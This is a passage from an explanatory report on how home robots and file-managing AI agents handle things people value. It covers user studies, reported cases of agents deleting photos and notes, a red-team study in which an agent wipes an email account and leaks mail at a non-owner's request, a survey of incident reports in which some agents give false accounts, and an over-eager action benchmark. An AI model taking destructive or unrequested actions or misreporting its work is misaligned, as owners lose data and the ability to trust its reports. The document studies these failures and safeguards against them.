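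Delays could add to the confusion. One participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about an earlier one. If the owner had picked up a second mug by then, she might say "this was my father's" about that mug while the robot stored the answer under the first. She might not notice, because the robot replied only that it had remembered. One participant complained that it didn't repeat what it had stored. Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot name the object and the fact it has recorded, and let the user correct or undo the entry.

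### When the people in a home disagree

In a shared home, the robot may also get instructions that conflict. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied how people judge a robot that cannot do what they asked and does something similar instead. They gave 162 people in the United States one of six written scenarios, 27 people to each. This table shows five of the scenarios and the share of responses that called the robot's substitute inappropriate:

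| Request | Obstacle | What the robot did instead | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the groceries on the kitchen counter | Another person had told it not to use the counter | Put them on the kitchen table | 11% |
| Bring a drink | The user did not say which drink | Chose one using the user's habits | 18% |
| Clean the kitchen table | Another person had told it not to touch the table | Cleaned the counter, based on the user's routine | 37% |
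| Fill the dining-room vase with flowers from the backyard | The robot could not go outside | Took flowers from the living-room vase | 51.9% |
| Walk the dogs | The robot was physically unable to | Opened the back door to let them out | 65% |

People did not object just because residents disagreed. Nearly everyone accepted the kitchen table in place of the counter, a substitution that respected both people's wishes and was easy to undo. Cleaning the counter troubled more people because the robot had used its knowledge of the user's routine, which one participant found "creepy". Opening the back door could endanger the dogs and make the home less secure.

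Participants also saw four versions of their scenario. When the robot did nothing and gave no explanation, 24.6% of responses called its behaviour appropriate. In the other three versions, the robot carried out the same substitute action with different amounts of explanation. The share was 47.5% when it named only the general type of problem, 67.9% when it gave the reason for the problem, and 76.5% when it also gave the reason for its choice. The added explanation alone raised approval by 29 percentage points.

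Lee and colleagues did not test a robot that did nothing and explained why, so these figures may reflect objections to the robot's silence as much as to its inaction. A robot that leaves both mugs on the shelf when it can't tell which one matters could get a better reception if it explains that one might be precious. Explanations also carry a risk for owners, who might approve of a mistaken action because the robot gave a plausible reason for it.

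In a second study, 24 people spoke to a physical robot called Temi about pictured scenarios that involved a risk to safety, a risk to privacy, or extra trouble for the user. Eight people considered each kind of scenario, and five of the eight in the safety group thought the robot should not attempt a substitute at all. One of the five listed "breaking my favorite vase" alongside fire and child safety as things a household can't risk. This was one person's passing remark, but it suggests that some owners would want a robot to stop and ask before endangering a favourite object, as it should before endangering a child.

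The people who considered how much extra trouble the robot might cause were more flexible. They wanted it to estimate the consequences of its substitute in time, effort, labour and money, and to go ahead if they were minor. They were content with a robot that sorted a child's toys imperfectly, but not with one that spilled the groceries, because somebody had to clean up and order more. Breaking the father's mug would count as minor by those measures, so the robot would need a separate rule for irreplaceable things.

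None of these conflicts was about what an object was worth. A household could also disagree about the mug, for example if the owner wants to keep it and her husband wants the shelf cleared. Moving the mug to a labelled box would be like putting the groceries on the table, because either of them could reverse it. Throwing it away would permanently settle the disagreement in his favour.

### What people do not want a robot to know

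Much of what would help a robot recognise a keepsake is also private information about its owner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, invited 36 people aged 3 to 67 from 15 American households to design a robot that respected their privacy. Eight households brought children. The participants met a Temi robot in a laboratory that resembled a living room, where a researcher controlled it. Each household marked on its own floor plan where the robot could go, then discussed situations such as a woman dictating a reminder about a surprise party while the robot rolled past.

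Most participants did not want to share data with the robot's manufacturer or anyone else outside the home without explicit permission, and many preferred to store it locally. Most also wanted separate profiles, so that one resident could not see what another had told the robot. Many said they had no particular secrets from the people they lived with, but one described individual privacy as a way to "keep peace between" housemates.

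Almost all the households wanted to restrict where or when the robot could operate. Many participants would teach it their routines, but they also wanted to review and delete what it had recorded. Such restrictions would limit what the robot could learn by observation. If the family had switched off its camera on the day the father gave his daughter the mug, or deleted the recording later, the robot would have to ask her about the mug. A robot barred from the bedroom would never see a shoebox of letters under the bed, but it also could not throw the box away.

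People differ in how much weight they give privacy. In the study by Lee and colleagues, only four of the eight people who considered privacy risks called them severe, and most put the robot's usefulness first as long as they were informed and in control. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues may have been more cautious because the whole session was about privacy. That study's sample was also small and well educated, with a four-year degree or higher in 14 of the 15 households. Still, an owner may not tolerate surveillance in return for better care of her things.

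The effort of protecting privacy bothered people too. One participant said it would be "a little too much" to keep telling the robot what not to collect. Some were willing to train a robot for a month or two if they could see it improving. Others wanted to do little more than share critical information, such as which objects the robot should avoid.

That minimal instruction would be enough for the two mugs. The owner could mark one as "keep", and the robot could obey without a recording of her life. It would have to apply the mark to everyone's requests, though, even if it kept her profile private. If her son later asked it to clear the shelf, the robot could hide her reasons from him, but leaving the mug there would still reveal that somebody wanted it.

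## What happens when software agents delete things people value?

Unlike the people in those studies, people who let software agents manage their files risk losing something of their own, and several have described what happened when an agent deleted their files. These agents use language models to issue commands on a person's computer, so they can erase years of photographs in seconds.

### Fifteen years of family photographs

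The AI company Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 as a file-managing agent for people who don't write code. According to Fortune (2026), its suggested uses included reorganising a downloads folder. A few weeks later, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop.

dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* reports that the agent asked to delete files it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder of photographs that his wife had taken over 15 years, of their children, friends' weddings and travels. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at over 15,000. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had run a powerful delete command on what it "thought was a separate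 empty folder".

The agent could have recognized that these photographs were valuable. The folder was named "photos", and a model trained on human writing has plenty of evidence that people treasure family pictures. The agent was mistaken about which files the command would erase, and it could have checked by listing the folder's contents, which would have shown that the folder wasn't empty. Davidov had permitted it to delete only temporary files, but that limit didn't protect the photographs once the agent had the wrong folder.

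Davidov couldn't find the photographs in the computer's trash or in iCloud, Apple's online storage. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, the command had bypassed the trash, iCloud had already synced the new arrangement, and he had no separate backup. Apple's support staff then told him that iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, which let him recover the photographs.

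The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as alleged. The evidence comes from Davidov himself, although he had little reason to invent a story that made him look careless.

### Lecture notes and a test copy

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. By his own account, Claude "deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus". PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reprints the agent's message in Polish, including its incorrect statement that nobody could restore the files. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports.

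Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting a syllabus, so the agent could have avoided this loss without knowing anything about Baude's courses. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the exact model and how it accessed his files remain undisclosed, so the cause is unclear.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The reported cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another stored elsewhere. The agent apparently followed the junction out of the test copy and treated the original files as part of the copy. It also erased the local record of earlier versions.

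Nobody has independently verified this account, and Cross mentions no recovery. If it is accurate, the developer was like an owner who tells the robot which mug is her father's and then watches it pick up the wrong one.

All three losses were large enough to attract attention. If an agent discarded one treasured file among hundreds of useless ones, the loss might never make the news, because the owner might not notice it for years. Published cases therefore probably under-represent losses of value that only an owner can see.

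### A study of 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. After labelling 100 reports by hand, they had an AI agent label the whole set and reviewed its work.

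The collection included 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. Across these 207 reports, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest leaked secrets such as passwords. The researchers could determine only some of the consequences in each report, so the percentages below leave out the unknown cases:

| What happened afterwards | Share of reports |
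|---|---|
| The user could recover easily | 31% |
| The user could recover with substantial effort | 29% |
| The user permanently lost part of the data | 17% |
| The user permanently lost all of the data | 23% |

In 68% of the reports with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Davidov and Baude were fairly lucky to get an immediate admission. Most users in the study (83%) still noticed the harm at once, but the study relies on user reports, so it misses people who never noticed.

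Some agents misunderstood how far their task extended. One was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Another tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. In 38 reports, agents ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from during a long session. So an owner who tells her agent at the start which folder matters may have to repeat this later.

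These figures describe reported failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary tidying job goes wrong. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, so losses among people who don't program are probably under-represented.

### What OpenClaw users wrote

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied both good and bad experiences in Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. From 1.1 million posts and comments written between January and April 2026, they kept 73,093 that described the writer's own use. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labelled what each writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and what resulted.

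The study does not count unwanted changes to files separately. Its closest category, "risk exposure", covers data loss, unwanted changes, and security, privacy and compliance problems, whether users experienced or only expected them. It accounts for 1,026 of the 44,767 posts that reported an outcome, or about 2.3%.

Most of these posts were about what the agent could access. In a sample of 20 that Ma and colleagues read closely, users wrote more about the access they had granted than about damage they had suffered. Some users limited that access. One ran the agent on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files", and another advised, "Just don't give it access to anything important." This is much like putting the mug in a cupboard, and it also depends on the user remembering what is important.

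The low share does not show that unwanted changes are rare. Early adopters on Reddit may be more careful or more skilled than other users, and someone who hasn't noticed a missing file won't post about it. Ma and colleagues also couldn't tell whether many posts came from the same person, and they warn that the model's labels are least reliable for infrequent categories. Still, the posts suggest that many users worry about access before anything goes wrong.

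### An agent that wiped its mail to keep a secret

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a more artificial study, shows how an agent can cause damage while trying to protect something. The team gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, memory and broad control of their own virtual machines, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

A researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. After she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her a second time.

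The reset erased the email setup on Ash's machine, so Chris could no longer use the agent for email. "You broke my toy," he wrote, and he had to reinstall the setup by hand. The reset did not delete the secret, because the message was still on the provider's server, where Chris could see it.

Ash had asked for confirmation twice before taking a drastic step, as a cautious agent should. But Ash asked Natalie, who had no authority over the account and lost nothing when it disappeared. A household robot could make the same mistake by asking the son whether it may clear his mother's shelf.

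Shapira and colleagues compare the failure to the frame problem, the classic AI difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Ash could have suggested that Natalie change the password. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how common they were, so the case shows only that such a failure can happen.

### Measuring changes that nobody requested

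*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that tests whether agents do more than the user authorised. Each task is harmless and the agent can complete it without overstepping. An agent fails if it takes an extra action that seems reasonable for the goal but the user never authorised.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, summarises the results of the test, which covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six underlying models in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what the agent was authorised to do, and in 0.0% when it did.

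The review takes this to mean that the agent was responding to the statement rather than inferring the limits from the task. An owner can therefore protect everything outside a folder by telling the agent to change only that folder, without having to list what she treasures. But an instruction like "organise the desktop" sets no such limit, and a treasured file may be inside the permitted folder anyway.

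These scores date from May 2026, and newer models may do better or worse. The benchmark counts unauthorised actions but doesn't measure how much anyone would mind them, so deleting an unwanted log file and deleting the only recording of a parent's voice could each count as one.

### What a copy can restore

Davidov's wife got her photographs back, but no service could have recovered a mug thrown in the rubbish. People value digital photographs for what they show, and an exact copy shows the same thing. A backup of Howells's lost hard drive would have given him access to his Bitcoin. Some impact measures wrongly treat the father's mug as recoverable because a shop sells an identical one, but for most files an identical copy does undo the loss.

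A trash folder, a delay before permanent deletion, or a snapshot (a saved record of the files at one moment) can protect a file even if the agent never recognises its value. A snapshot can also restore an arrangement, such as the order in which somebody had sorted a folder.

How long the computer keeps deleted files matters a great deal. Suppose the owner has two folders that look alike to the agent, with the same values as the mugs: +1 for deleting the unwanted one and −500 for permanently losing the cherished one. The agent deletes both, and the computer keeps them for *T* years. She opens the cherished folder once a year on average, at random times, and restores it if she finds it missing. The chance that she doesn't look for it in time is e^(−*T*), so her expected value is

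1 − 500 · e^(−*T*).

| How long the computer keeps deleted files | Chance that she notices in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | −460 |
| 1 year | 63% | −183 |
| 5 years | 99.3% | −2.4 |
| 10 years | 99.995% | +0.98 |

If the delay is longer than about 6.2 years, she does better than with an agent that deletes nothing. At ten years she gets almost her best outcome of +1, although the agent never learned which folder she cherished. Storing a few unwanted folders for that long costs little, though few people could keep everything a robot clears from their shelves.

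The 30-day limit was enough for Davidov because the agent told him about the deletion immediately. It would have been too short for scans of the letters under the bed, which their owner might not look at for eleven years. A list of deleted files would help her only if she read it and recognised the file name.

Keeping deleted files also reduces people's privacy. Natalie wanted the email gone, but it was still on the server. The families who designed a household robot with Li and colleagues wanted to delete what it had recorded. A long delay before permanent deletion protects people from an agent's mistakes, but it also keeps things they deleted on purpose.

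### When no copy survives

Backups can fail. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, had lost a finished season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to re-edit the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. The report doesn't give the agent's instructions, so we can't tell what it should have known.

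An agent can also destroy the backup. Cross describes an agent that reportedly deleted both the working data and the backups of a company called PocketOS while fixing a problem in a test system. Synchronised storage may protect less than people expect because it can copy a deletion to every device, as Davidov found. Baude recovered his notes because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not change them. A backup is a weak safeguard if the agent can write to the drive that holds it.

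Restoring a backup can't undo some actions. If an agent emails somebody's unfinished letter to their estranged brother, restoring the draft won't make him forget what he read. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him. The owner still had every message but could no longer control who had read them. Zhong and colleagues similarly treat password leaks as irreversible. Replacing a password doesn't undo what somebody did with it in the meantime.

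### When people stop reading approval requests

Agents could ask permission before every action that a backup can't reverse. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells users that Cowork always requires permission before permanently deleting files, but adds that no protection removes all risk. Permission didn't protect Davidov, for example, because he approved a description of some files and the agent's command erased different ones.

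Zhong and colleagues report that users tire of frequent approval requests and often approve everything blindly, or switch to "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. OpenClaw users complained about having to approve steps they had already authorised, and about requests that appeared on a machine where nobody could see them. They were happier when they could set a limit beforehand or check the work afterwards. Choosing better questions would reduce interruptions, but even a well-chosen question can mislead users if it describes the wrong files.

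Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to reduce the need for such questions. This file system holds an agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts them. YoloFS also takes snapshots so the agent can inspect what each command changed and undo it. It still prompts the user about access to sensitive files, and users can adjust the access rules as the agent works.

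On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed less input from the user. The researchers also designed 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them in place.

Those three tasks are the closest to the case of the two mugs, because the agent could see exactly what it had changed but had no sign that the change was unwelcome. YoloFS kept the originals, as a robot might put both mugs in a labelled box in the cellar. The user could still reject the changes if they read the list before accepting it and recognised what they would lose.
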